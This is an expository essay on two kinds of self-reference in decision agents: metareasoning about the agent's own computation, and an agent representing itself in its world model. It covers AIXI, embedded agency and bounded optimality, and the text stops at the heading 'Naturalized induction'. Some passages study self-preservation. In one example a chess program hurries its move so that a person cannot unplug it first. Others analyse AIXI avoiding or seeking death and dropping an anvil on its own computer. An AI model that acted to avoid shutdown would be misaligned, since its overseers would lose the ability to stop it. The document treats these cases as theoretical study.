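# Reasoning about one's own computation and representing oneself in a world model: two kinds of self-reference in decision agents

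## The two kinds of self-reference

A decision agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or the consumer in an economist's model. Theories of such agents usually describe the world the agent acts on but not the agent itself. Researchers have included the agent in two ways. In the first, the agent treats its own thinking as something to choose, so a chess program's options include searching a position further as well as moving the knight. In the second, the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, as an object that runs on hardware and that other things in the world can affect, copy or switch off.

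Two chess programs show the difference, though each refers to itself in some sense. One decides at every turn whether to search a move deeper before it plays, but it has no information about the computer it runs on or who might unplug it. The other models the whole room as well as the board, including the computer that runs it and the person who may unplug that computer, but it can't change how deep it searches.

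### The agent-environment loop

Both programs are variations on a standard picture from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. In each turn, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward can be sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

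The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Two functions describe everything that happens. The policy takes a history and returns a probability for each action the agent might take next. The environment takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible percept. These definitions come from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which scores a policy by the expected sum of its future rewards, counting later rewards for less. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest score. The environment may depend on the whole history, and it includes any other players. In chess, the rules and the opponent's fixed policy together form a single environment from the program's point of view, and the program itself is outside that environment.

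The programmer of a chess engine knows the rules of chess. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised agent for the case in which the agent doesn't know what environment it faces. Hutter writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum on the right runs over programs *q*, each a candidate for the environment. A universal computer *U* runs *q* on the agent's actions and prints a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the candidates whose output agrees with the history and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the line describes how AIXI plans from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. It takes the best action at each of its own turns and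 averages over percepts at each of the environment's turns, much as a chess program looks ahead by alternating its own moves with replies. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments under that weighting, though AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment. No computer can run it exactly, and Hutter calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

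This loop leaves out the time an agent needs to think. The policy returns its answer no matter how much work the answer would take. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that an actual agent designed to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never take an action. The loop also leaves out the agent's body, the machine that evaluates the policy, so nothing in the environment can damage or alter that machine.

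### Adding choices about computation

One response to the missing time is to enlarge the set of actions. A meta-action is a choice about the agent's own computation, such as running a program, searching further or stopping. An object-level action is an act on the outside world, such as playing a move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) frames the difference as a pair of questions: reasoning seeks an answer to "what should I do?", and metareasoning to "how should I decide what to do?" (Usage varies. In *Metareasoning*, a manifesto for the field, the "object level" is the reasoning itself, and acts in the world belong to a "ground level".)

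In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) treat this as a separate sequential decision problem. The state is the list of results that the agent's computations have returned so far. In each state the agent may run another computation, at a fixed cost *c*, or stop. If it stops, it takes the object-level action with the highest expected utility given those results, and that expected utility is its reward. For the chess program, a computation might be one more simulated line of play after a knight capture. The result changes the program's estimate of the capture but not the board. Simulating a line costs *c* however bad its moves are, whereas a blunder on the board may lose the game. To decide well, the program has to weigh the likely improvement in its final choice against the cost of the computation. Researchers call the net gain the value of computation.

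Such a program already represents itself to a degree, because it needs a rule for how each computation will change its own beliefs. But that rule belongs to a separate model. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) distinguishes an ordinary decision process, which formalises interaction with an external environment, from a meta-level process, which formalises interaction with an internal, computational environment whose states are states of knowledge. In the chess program, these two processes interact only when the search stops and the program makes a move. The designer sets the cost *c* as a number, and nothing in the model connects it with electricity, the physical processor, or a person who could unplug the machine.

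### Adding the agent to the world model

Self-representation means that the agent's world model includes the agent itself as a part of the world. In one form, the model contains the agent's program as a process running on some machine. The chess program that models the room does this. Its model predicts that if the person pulls the cable, the process will stop and no further moves will come. It could also predict that a new version of the program file will play different moves. In *Embedded Agency*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, Garriga Alonso (2019) made the general point that a brain or a computer implements the algorithm that makes the decisions, and that changing the brain or computer can change the algorithm.

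Alternatively, the model can contain only the agent's actions, as events to predict. Meulemans and colleagues replace the separate policy and environment with a single probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, which they call a universe. Given a history, a universe assigns probabilities to the agent's next action in the same way as to the next percept. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and it learns about itself and its surroundings from one stream of evidence. If the chess program plays against a copy of itself, its own tendency to move its queen early is evidence about what its opponent will do.

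According to Meulemans and colleagues, an agent that predicts its own actions does not necessarily represent itself as part of the world. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, predicts its actions with one model and its percepts with another. They class it as separate from its environment because its model of itself is not part of its model of the world. Similarly, a chess program could keep accurate statistics on its own openings in one file and a map of the room in another, but it would never predict that pulling its cable would end its play.

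The two kinds of self-reference are easy to conflate. In 2012, Hutter described self-awareness as what allows an agent to reason about its own thoughts. He suggested that, technically, this might require only that the agent have and use a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, as well as a model of the world. He left open whether AIXI is self-aware in that sense. Hay and colleagues' formulation suggests that an agent needs less than this to manage its own thinking. To choose among computations, it needs a cost and a set of probable results for each one, and it need not appear in its own world model.

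An agent can therefore have both kinds of self-reference, only one, or neither. A program that searches to a fixed depth and models only the board has neither, and AIXI as defined above also has neither. Hutter also imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose actions would control a loudspeaker, limbs and possibly some internal functions. If those functions included its own computation, the robot would have meta-actions of a sort, but its policy would still be outside the world it models. Only a chess program with both kinds could use its world model to predict that another thirty seconds of search would give the person time to reach the plug, and move immediately for that reason. It would then estimate the harm from thinking longer using its world model instead of relying on the designer's guess.

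### Cartesian and embedded agents

A Cartesian agent is modeled as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. Such agents are also called "dualistic" or "decoupled". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply the label to the original AIXI, which adapts its actions to what it perceives but assumes that nothing in the environment will overwrite its policy. They note that it is usually compared to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment it acts on, and that environment computes it.

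The best-known account of the contrast comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) explains it through two characters, Alexei and Emmy, and the survey *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) develops the problems that follow. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, so he is unsure only about which one it is, not about how any given game would respond to his button presses. He may press a button to rule out some of these games, but not to change how he thinks. He can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible.

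Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. Alexei has a function from button presses to outcomes and can look for the best input, but Emmy has no such function, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei. They lack well-defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their environment, so Emmy can't store even one fully detailed hypothesis about how the world works. They can reason about and improve themselves. And they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them, so some threats to Emmy come from inside her.

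Demski and Garrabrant use these differences to divide the subject into four problem areas, though they warn that the areas are facets of a single problem. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world, and when the world may contain copies or predictors of the agent. Embedded world-models is the problem of making good models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor, or growing into one, without losing the goals it was meant to serve. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent unified, with no internal process working against the whole.

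Alexei lacks both kinds of self-reference. He doesn't optimise his own thinking, and he doesn't exist in the world he thinks about. Comparing him with Emmy therefore can't show which kind of self-reference causes which problem. Which of these problems could an agent face if it gained only meta-actions, and which require it to be in its own world model?

Logical uncertainty, which Demski and Garrabrant place under embedded world-models, is uncertainty about the results of computations that the agent hasn't run. It seems to call for reasoning about one's own computation, since an agent that can choose to run a computation can at least partly reduce this uncertainty. The case of the person by the plug seems to call for representing oneself in a world model, since even a well-judged search through chess positions won't reveal a cable that the model doesn't contain. Subsystem alignment is harder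 to classify, because starting a subroutine is a meta-action, but the agent also needs some model of the subroutine to foresee that it might pursue its own ends.

Self-representation also brings difficulties that Alexei never had. A fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world. And an agent that models itself well enough may know which action it will take. Every alternative then has probability zero, so the standard way to calculate an alternative's consequences, conditioning on the agent taking it, requires dividing zero by zero. Some of the problems in the decision-theory area therefore arise because the agent appears in its own model, so putting it there can't solve them all.

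Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be illuminating even if nobody would run it. They object that AIXI defines rationality through an agent much bigger than the world it learns about. On their view, an embedded agent has to solve several problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves, and a better approximation of AIXI would not solve them. A sceptic could still say that all of this is only a complaint about idealisation, because AIXI is too big to run, every real program approximates it, and good meta-actions are simply how to approximate it well. Demski and Garrabrant's view is plausible, but their survey is informal and relies more on worked examples than on theorems. Formal results on AIXI itself have been slow to arrive. The most direct way to embed AIXI is to model its actions and percepts with one universal distribution, and as late as 2025 Wyeth and Hutter observed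 that researchers usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

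## Computations as actions: metareasoning from the 1980s to 2018

### Counting the cost of thinking

Standard decision theory gives an agent no reason to stop thinking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of Bayesian lore, sometimes called Good's Principle, that a rational decision maker never turns down free information, because at worst it leaves her where she started. If thinking is also free, the same argument applies to every additional minute of thought, so an agent has a reason to stop only if thinking longer has some drawback.

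In 1968 I. J. Good, the British statistician behind the principle, suggested a way to account for the cost of computation: control a chess program's search by estimating how much each further step would improve the choice of move. According to Hay and colleagues, J. E. Matheson independently published the same idea that year, borrowing from an existing theory of the value of outside information. Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I maximises expected utility and ignores the cost of inference. Type II, in his 1971 definition as quoted by Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

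The idea had a practical use in medicine. A program that diagnoses patients by calculating probabilities may, in the worst case, need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the patient can't always wait. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), split the value of running a reasoning procedure into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action available once the procedure has run. The inference-related value is the loss in utility from running it, mainly through delay, although Horvitz also counted a physician's difficulty in following the program's rationale. The net value of a computation is the gain in object-related value minus this loss. He wanted "knowledge about the reasoner in the reasoning problem", meaning knowledge of how well its procedures perform and how much utility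 is lost by running them.

This only works if the program has something useful to offer when it stops early. Horvitz therefore favoured "flexible" procedures, whose answers improve steadily with time and converge on the ideal answer. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when to stop one. Suppose that after *t* seconds the answer is worth $1-e^{-kt}$, so that improvement is fast at first and then tails off, and that each second of delay costs *c*. The program should stop when the next instant of improvement is worth exactly what it costs, which happens at

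$$t^*=-\frac{\ln(c/k)}{k}.$$

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If the patient's condition makes delay twice as harmful, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

A program like this can decide in advance when to stop, because its model specifies how good the answer will be at each moment. Search is rarely that predictable. A chess program may discover after examining one line of play that the move it currently ranks highest loses a rook, or it may examine a thousand lines and find nothing of interest. Whether it should continue depends on what the earlier computations found and what the next one might find.

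### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the general treatment in a series of works that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and they applied it to a program that plays Othello. Their approach requires an explicit model of the results that each computation might return. Let *b* stand for the agent's present beliefs, and let *U(b)* be the expected utility of the object-level action that looks best given those beliefs. Running a computation *c* will change the beliefs to some *b′*. The agent doesn't know which *b′* it will get, but it can assign a probability to each. If it plans to act straight after this one computation, the value of computation is

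$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[U(b')\big]-U(b)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The first term on the right is the utility the agent expects if it runs the computation and then chooses its best action given the result, averaged over the possible results. The second term is the utility it expects if it acts now. The third is the utility it loses by running the computation.

In an invented example, action X is worth 5 and action Y is worth either 0 or 8, with equal chance. A computation would reveal which, but running it lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. Y is worth 4 on average, so an agent that acts now picks X and gets 5. If the agent runs the computation first, it takes Y when Y is worth 8 and X when Y is worth 0, so the action it takes is worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 on average. The value of computation is therefore 6.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the agent should run it.

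Information about the options has value here only if it can change the agent's choice, so all of the gain comes from the half of cases in which the agent switches. If X were worth 9 instead of 5, the agent would learn just as much about Y from the computation, but it would choose X whatever the result, and the value of computation would be −0.5.

That is also why looking one step ahead makes an agent stop too early. Suppose X is again worth 5, but Y is now the sum of two unknowns, each equally likely to be 0 or 3, and revealing either one costs 0.1. Y is worth 3 on average. If the agent reveals a 3, its estimate of Y rises to 4.5, still below 5. If it reveals a 0, the estimate falls to 1.5. Neither result changes the choice, so the one-step value of the computation is −0.1, and an agent that looks only one step ahead takes X immediately. But revealing both unknowns would be worthwhile. A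 quarter of the time both are 3, so Y is worth 6 and beats X by 1. That raises the expected result by 0.25 at a cost of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.05.

Real problems have the same structure. *Learning to select computations* describes an emergency manager who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation of the storm may never be enough to make her confident that staying is safe, while two or three might be. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends further computation, the optimal rule does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. In their tests with 25 options, reducing the penalty for each computation soon stopped helping the one-step rule, because it quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

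The definition of the value of computation that Russell and Wefald took as their ideal therefore looks all the way ahead. It assumes that the agent runs *c* first, then continues in the best possible way, and finally stops after some number *N* of computations with beliefs $b_N$:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U(b_N)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{cost}(c_i)\;\Big|\;c_1=c\Big]-U(b).$$

The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value. To calculate a computation's value, the agent has to know what the best way to continue would involve.

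### The metalevel decision process

A Markov decision process is a decision problem that unfolds in steps, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. The choice between computing and stopping that Hay and colleagues set out, in work they first presented in 2012, has this form. In the notation that Frederick Callaway and his co-authors used in *Learning to select computations*, a metalevel Markov decision process has four parts, $(\mathcal B,\mathcal A,T,r)$:

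- $\mathcal B$ is the set of belief states. Each is a probability distribution over whatever the agent is unsure of.
- $\mathcal A$ is the set of computations, together with ⊥, the option to stop.
- $T(b,c,b')$ is the probability that running *c* with beliefs *b* will lead to beliefs *b′*.
- *r* is the reward: −cost(*c*) for a computation and *U(b)* for stopping.

The transitions are the least familiar part, since they are the agent's predictions of its own future beliefs. In Hay and colleagues' standard example, a program starts out knowing nothing about how often a certain move wins, and simulates games to find out. After *s* wins in *n* games, it estimates the chance of winning at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With three wins in four games, the estimate is 4/6, or 2/3. That is also the probability that the next simulated game will be a win, so the estimate will rise to 5/7 with probability 2/3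 and fall to 4/7 with probability 1/3. Weighted by these probabilities, the new estimate still averages 2/3, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise on average should already have a higher estimate.

The agent can now solve the two-unknowns problem by working backwards. Suppose it has already found a 3. Revealing the second unknown gives 6 half the time and 5 otherwise, so it is worth 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4, compared with 5 for stopping. If it has found a 0, Y can't exceed 3, so the agent should stop and take X for 5. The first computation is therefore worth (5.4 + 5)/2 − 0.1 = 5.1. The value of computation at the start is 0.10, twice the gain from the fixed plan, because the agent skips the second computation half the time.

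Solving the whole process also shows, surprisingly, that an optimal agent can incur more computation cost than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues proved that this cannot happen on average: under the optimal rule, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation (0.25/0.1, or 2.5, in the example just given). But it can happen in a particular case. Suppose one option wins half the time and another wins either one third or two thirds of the time. Only the difference between wins and losses matters in the simulations of the second option. If the cost of a computation is low enough, the optimal rule keeps simulating while this difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the results can alternate for an arbitrarily long time. The agent continues even after the total cost exceeds the value of the decision, because past costs cannot be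 recovered and the next simulation is as worthwhile as the first.

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) still uses the formalism's four parts. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for anything much larger than a toy problem, so most of the work has gone into approximations.

Hay and colleagues tested their method on Go. The standard method at the time, UCT, chose which line of play to simulate next as if it were a gambler choosing between slot machines. A gambler loses money on bad pulls, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT gave too little attention to moves that looked poor so far. It also had no rule for when to stop. The researchers modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to begin each simulated line with the move for which further simulation had the highest estimated value, and to use UCT for the moves after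 that. When no simulation's estimated value exceeded a small fixed threshold, the program played its move and saved the unused simulations for later turns.

They played this version against ordinary UCT on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games at each setting and between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations per move. At 10,000 simulations it won 64% of the time. The advantage was smaller at the low end of the range, because stopping early led to bad moves, and at the high end, because the saved simulations added little later on. This is good evidence that choosing computations well can improve play on the same budget, but weaker evidence for the particular theory, because the threshold came from a calibration experiment and the value estimates were only upper bounds. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, raises the further problem that the method treats each first move as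 having a fixed value that simulations gradually uncover. The value of a move depends on how well the program plays afterwards, which itself improves with more computation.

Callaway and his co-authors developed Bayesian metalevel policy search, in which a program learns how to choose its computations. The method uses the fact that the benefit of computing, before costs, normally lies between the benefit of one further computation and the benefit of learning everything, which are both easier to calculate. It scores each computation by a weighted average of these two and a third quantity, the benefit of learning everything relevant to that computation, minus a multiple of the cost. The program only has to learn good weights. In the two-unknowns problem, the benefit of one computation is 0 and the benefit of learning everything is 0.25. An equal mix of the two gives 0.125, which exceeds the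 cost of 0.1, so an agent with those weights would continue where the one-step agent stops.

*Learning to select computations* reports a test on problems small enough to solve exactly. The agent had to choose between two and five options with unknown chances of success. It could run up to 24 simulations first, at a cost of between 0.0001 and 0.1 each. Across these settings, with 2,000 test rounds for each, the optimal rule scored 0.6596 on average after costs, and the learned rule scored 0.6535. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of steps ahead but only at computations about a single option, scored 0.6559. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and a standard deep-learning agent scored 0.58 after five million training steps. Always running every simulation scored only 0.20. Looking one step ahead thus lost about 9% of the achievable score, while refusing to stop lost more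 than two thirds of it. (More recent learning agents, including language models, learn to control their computation on much larger problems.)

### The regress

Deciding which computation to run also takes computation. In the two-unknowns problem, finding the plan that gains 0.10 required working backwards through the possible results. If that work lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, the agent would have done better to take X without thinking. It could first calculate whether the plan is worth finding, but that calculation also lowers its payoff, and deciding whether to do it takes a further calculation, and so on. Horvitz noted in 1987 that the best decision about computation might depend on reasoning at an arbitrarily high level.

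The problem is worst for an agent that tries to metareason perfectly. Sezener argues that if the reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because an agent without it can reach the same answer with less computation. He compares this to training a neural network. Random changes take little computation but rarely help. Newton's method makes the locally best change at each step, but each step takes a lot of computation. Rough steps in approximately the right direction often work better than either, because many of them can be made with the computation needed for one optimal step. By analogy, a small amount of metareasoning is usually best.

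Horvitz and Breese tried to say how much. They divided the total time that an agent spends on a problem into three parts:

$$t=t_e+t_m+t_{mm}.$$

Here $t_e$ is the time spent solving the problem (execution), $t_m$ is the time spent beforehand finding a better way to solve it (metareasoning), and $t_{mm}$ is the time spent deciding how to split the remaining time between the two.

As an example of the split, suppose that metareasoning raises the speed *k* of the earlier procedure, whose answer is worth $1-e^{-kt}$. In this invented case, *k* starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 for every second of metareasoning, and the goal is an answer worth 90% of a perfect one. Without metareasoning, execution takes about 23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese's condition for the minimum total time gives 3.8 seconds of metareasoning and then 4.8 seconds of execution, or 8.6 seconds in all. Any further metareasoning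 would take more time than it saved.

They stopped the regress by treating $t_{mm}$ as a small constant. This is reasonable in their model because the best split follows from a formula with a few known numbers, and evaluating it takes the same short time for every problem. But people, not the agent, had already derived the formula and measured how quickly metareasoning speeds up execution.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied how hard it is, in general, to decide when to think and when to act. One of their examples is a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover can either do what its current plan recommends or let its planning program run one more instruction while the storm keeps moving. Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than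 running the planning program to the end, so if planning takes *n* steps, finding the schedule takes at most some fixed power of *n*. They also showed that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The result helps little in practice because of the method used in the proof, which is to run the planning program until it finishes, record every state it passes through, and then work out when it would have been best to interrupt it. By then the rover has already computed the full plan, which interrupting was meant to avoid. Lin and colleagues did not prove that every method has this flaw, but they couldn't rule it out without further assumptions about the planner. Their theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will behave. And since metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than planning,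 the rover has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which leads back to the regress. Lin and colleagues concluded that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical" and returned to looking one step ahead.

In practice the regress matters less when metareasoning takes little time compared with the computations it chooses between. *Learning to select computations* tested this in the tornado case. An emergency manager had 24 hours of supercomputer time to divide between simulations of 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds, so the choosing displaced at most one simulation over the whole day. It also led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly did. But these timings exclude training, because the program had learned its weights before any tornado approached.

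### Bounded optimality

In each of these cases, someone ends the regress before the agent starts running, by deriving a formula or training a rule. Russell and Subramanian made this the centre of their theory. They argued that Good's type II rationality is the wrong goal because, as they read it, it requires the best deliberation on each particular decision. A chess program with a minute to move would have to run whichever search finds the best move within that minute, and no one can identify that search without doing a great deal of searching. The metalevel decision process partly avoids this problem because it values a computation by its expected results rather than by hindsight, but it still leaves out the computation needed to choose. In any case, a designer controls only the program and not each deliberation it carries out.

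An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for its machine and its surroundings:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E).$$

*M* is the machine, $\mathcal L_M$ is the finite set of programs that it can run, and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in those environments, where time passes while the program computes. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose perfect moves if it had enough time, but in a timed game it would run out of time long before choosing one, so its *V* would be low. An ordinary computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an astronomical but finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score under tournament conditions, even if nobody can find it.

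This removes the regress from the agent. Any metareasoning the program does runs on *M*, and *V* already includes the time it takes. The best program might do a lot of metareasoning, or a little, or follow a fixed routine that its designer found by metareasoning. The definition does not include the designer's effort.

Russell and Subramanian worked the idea out for a machine that sorts mail. The machine tries to read the zip code on each letter and must route the letter before the next one arrives, at a time it can't predict. It has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. In one small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running only the most accurate procedure is worth 0.21, because 70% of the time the deadline comes before it finishes.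 Running the 5-second procedure, either alone or after the 2-second one, is worth 0.25, and no program does better.

In a larger simulation, they gave the sorter 40 possible networks and calculated the best sequence in advance. At the arrival rate that suited the machine best, about six letters a minute, the sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sorter follows the sequence until a letter arrives and then uses the best answer it has, without making any decisions about its own computation while it runs.

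Russell and Subramanian could find the best program when it was a fixed sequence of procedures, but they expected this to be hard for richer programs. They therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a program must do at least as well as its rivals when its machine is faster than theirs by some constant factor. They showed how to build programs that meet this standard whatever the time pressure, by running a series of procedures, each with twice the time limit of the one before. If each procedure is the best for its time limit, a machine four times as fast is enough. They assumed that the designer knows, or can learn from examples, how good each procedure is. Their theorem on learning limits how much errors in those estimates can reduce the program's value, but the learning takes place outside the agent.

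### What these models contain of the agent

A metalevel decision process contains the agent's beliefs, a list of computations, the ways each computation might change the beliefs, and a penalty for each computation. It doesn't contain the rule that chooses between the computations, or the machine that applies the rule. Callaway and his co-authors list as a limitation that their method assumes "an exact model of its own computational architecture". That architecture consists only of the computations and their effects on belief, so modeling it isn't self-representation. A designer could add a 5% chance that a computation returns the wrong answer, but the error rate would be a fixed number, like the penalty, and wouldn't depend on physical conditions such as the temperature of the room.

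Lin and colleagues include more of the agent in their model than anyone else in this line of work. Each state combines the state of the world with the complete configuration of the planning program, including the contents of its memory. Because the storm moves while the rover thinks, the penalty for thinking comes from the world model rather than from a number the designer sets. This limits what the case of the person by the plug can show. Suppose a chess program's world model covers the room and includes an action of doing nothing, and that the game ends if the cable comes out. The program can then foresee the danger of waiting and move at once, without any description of itself as a program running on the computer in the corner.

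There are still things it can't work out. When the agent thinks, Lin and colleagues calculate the probability of the next state by multiplying two separate numbers:

$$T(s,\text{think},s')\cdot T^{B}(\chi,\chi').$$

The first number is the chance that the world goes from *s* to *s′* while the agent does nothing. The second is 1 if the planning program's next instruction takes it from configuration χ to χ′, and 0 otherwise. The first doesn't depend on the configuration, and the second doesn't depend on the state of the world, so in this model the sandstorm can destroy the rover but can't change a digit in its memory, and no one can read the rover's plan before the rover acts on it. The world and the program interact only when the rover carries out an action. Neither number includes the rule that decides between thinking and acting.

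Bounded optimality suggests that these gaps might not matter. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, and an agent may do the right thing without reasoning at all. Suppose the designer of a chess program knows about the plug. She could write a program that moves immediately whenever its camera shows someone near the wall. If that program scores best across the rooms where it will play, it is the best program for its situation. It contains no model of itself, the cable or the person, but it suits its embedding because the designer represented that embedding when she wrote it.

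Their definitions treat the machine *M* as a fixed interpreter and let the environment affect the program only through what the program perceives, so nothing in the environment can damage the machine or rewrite the program. One could remove that restriction and still rank programs by their outcomes, and the ranking would not require the best program to represent itself. This is a serious objection to the claim that embedded agents need self-representation, since perhaps only their designers need it.

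The strength of the objection depends on how much the designer can foresee. The camera rule fails the first time someone switches off the power from another room. Russell and Subramanian identified agents that learn as an open problem. If such an agent's program is too small to hold everything it will need, they wrote, there may be no stable best program, and the agent will have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete. It then has to compare programs, as the designer did, by how well each would do on this machine in this world. It could do that by trial and error, without a model of itself, provided it survives its errors.

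## Agents missing from their own world models: 2000 to 2015

An agent that learns by trial and error needs some way to foresee the errors it wouldn't survive. Critics of AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment, argued that a robot running it might crush its own computer to see what happens. They thought computing power could not prevent this because AIXI's hypotheses leave out the process that chooses its actions.

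### Actions as inputs

For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter, an environment ν gives the probabilities

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts up to time *t* and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions. The double bar separates what the hypothesis predicts from what it takes as given. A percept may depend on any action up to that point, but no hypothesis assigns a probability to an action.

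Suppose AIXI controls a robot from a computer in the same room. A good hypothesis can describe that computer in detail, including the cable that connects it to the robot. But the hypothesis can't be used to predict the robot's next action from the state of the computer. Each action is given to the hypothesis as input, and this could continue even after the computer it describes had been destroyed.

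AIXI can't solve this by adding a hypothesis that computes AIXI. It is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can reproduce its choices. (A computable approximation has the related problem that it is too big to simulate itself.)

### The anvil problem

The best-known illustration, the anvil problem, comes from LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed these questions at length before 2015. In it, an AIXI robot earns rewards for scientific discoveries, and its programmers let it design its own experiments. It has dropped anvils on many things but never on its own computer. If it expects the result to be informative, and therefore to bring more reward later, it drops one there too.

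The critics argued that adding hypotheses in which the percepts stop would not fix this, because AIXI would give them too little weight. A program that stops printing percepts when the anvil lands needs extra instructions, so it is longer than an otherwise identical program that keeps printing, and AIXI gives longer programs less weight. Nothing AIXI has experienced favors the longer program, because both programs make the same predictions while the computer is intact.

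It would be wrong, though, to claim that AIXI can't represent its own death at all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another one. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death:

$$L_\nu = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid \text{history},a_t).$$

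If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and takes no more actions. Martin and colleagues proved that a reward-maximising agent treats this as it would treat a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment and can earn positive rewards will therefore avoid certain death. But if all its rewards are negative, it will seek death, because 0 is then the best outcome available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does, but here it can make a self-preserving agent suicidal.

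AIXI must also learn how dangerous its environment is, and it does this badly. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of the risk of death, along the history it experiences, falls towards zero whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: the world is safe, or each step carries a 10% risk of death. It starts with an estimated risk of 5% per step. After it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the estimated risk is down to about 1%, even though the true risk may still be 10%. However, AIXI's estimate for actions it has never tried can stay high, so it won't necessarily drop the anvil.

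A change to the agent's computer is harder to represent than the computer's destruction. Suppose the anvil only dents the computer, and the robot chooses worse actions from then on. The robot still receives percepts, so there is no shortfall in the probabilities. The dent changes how the computer selects actions, and AIXI has no hypotheses about that.

People believed for centuries in immaterial souls and still kept clear of falling rocks, as a defender of AIXI can point out, but they also felt pain. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. An engineer could give AIXI a similar warning by fitting sensors to the computer's case and lowering the reward whenever something hits it. This would probably prevent many accidents, but the designer would still have to foresee the danger, as with the chess program that moves at once when its camera shows someone near the wall.

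### Naturalized induction

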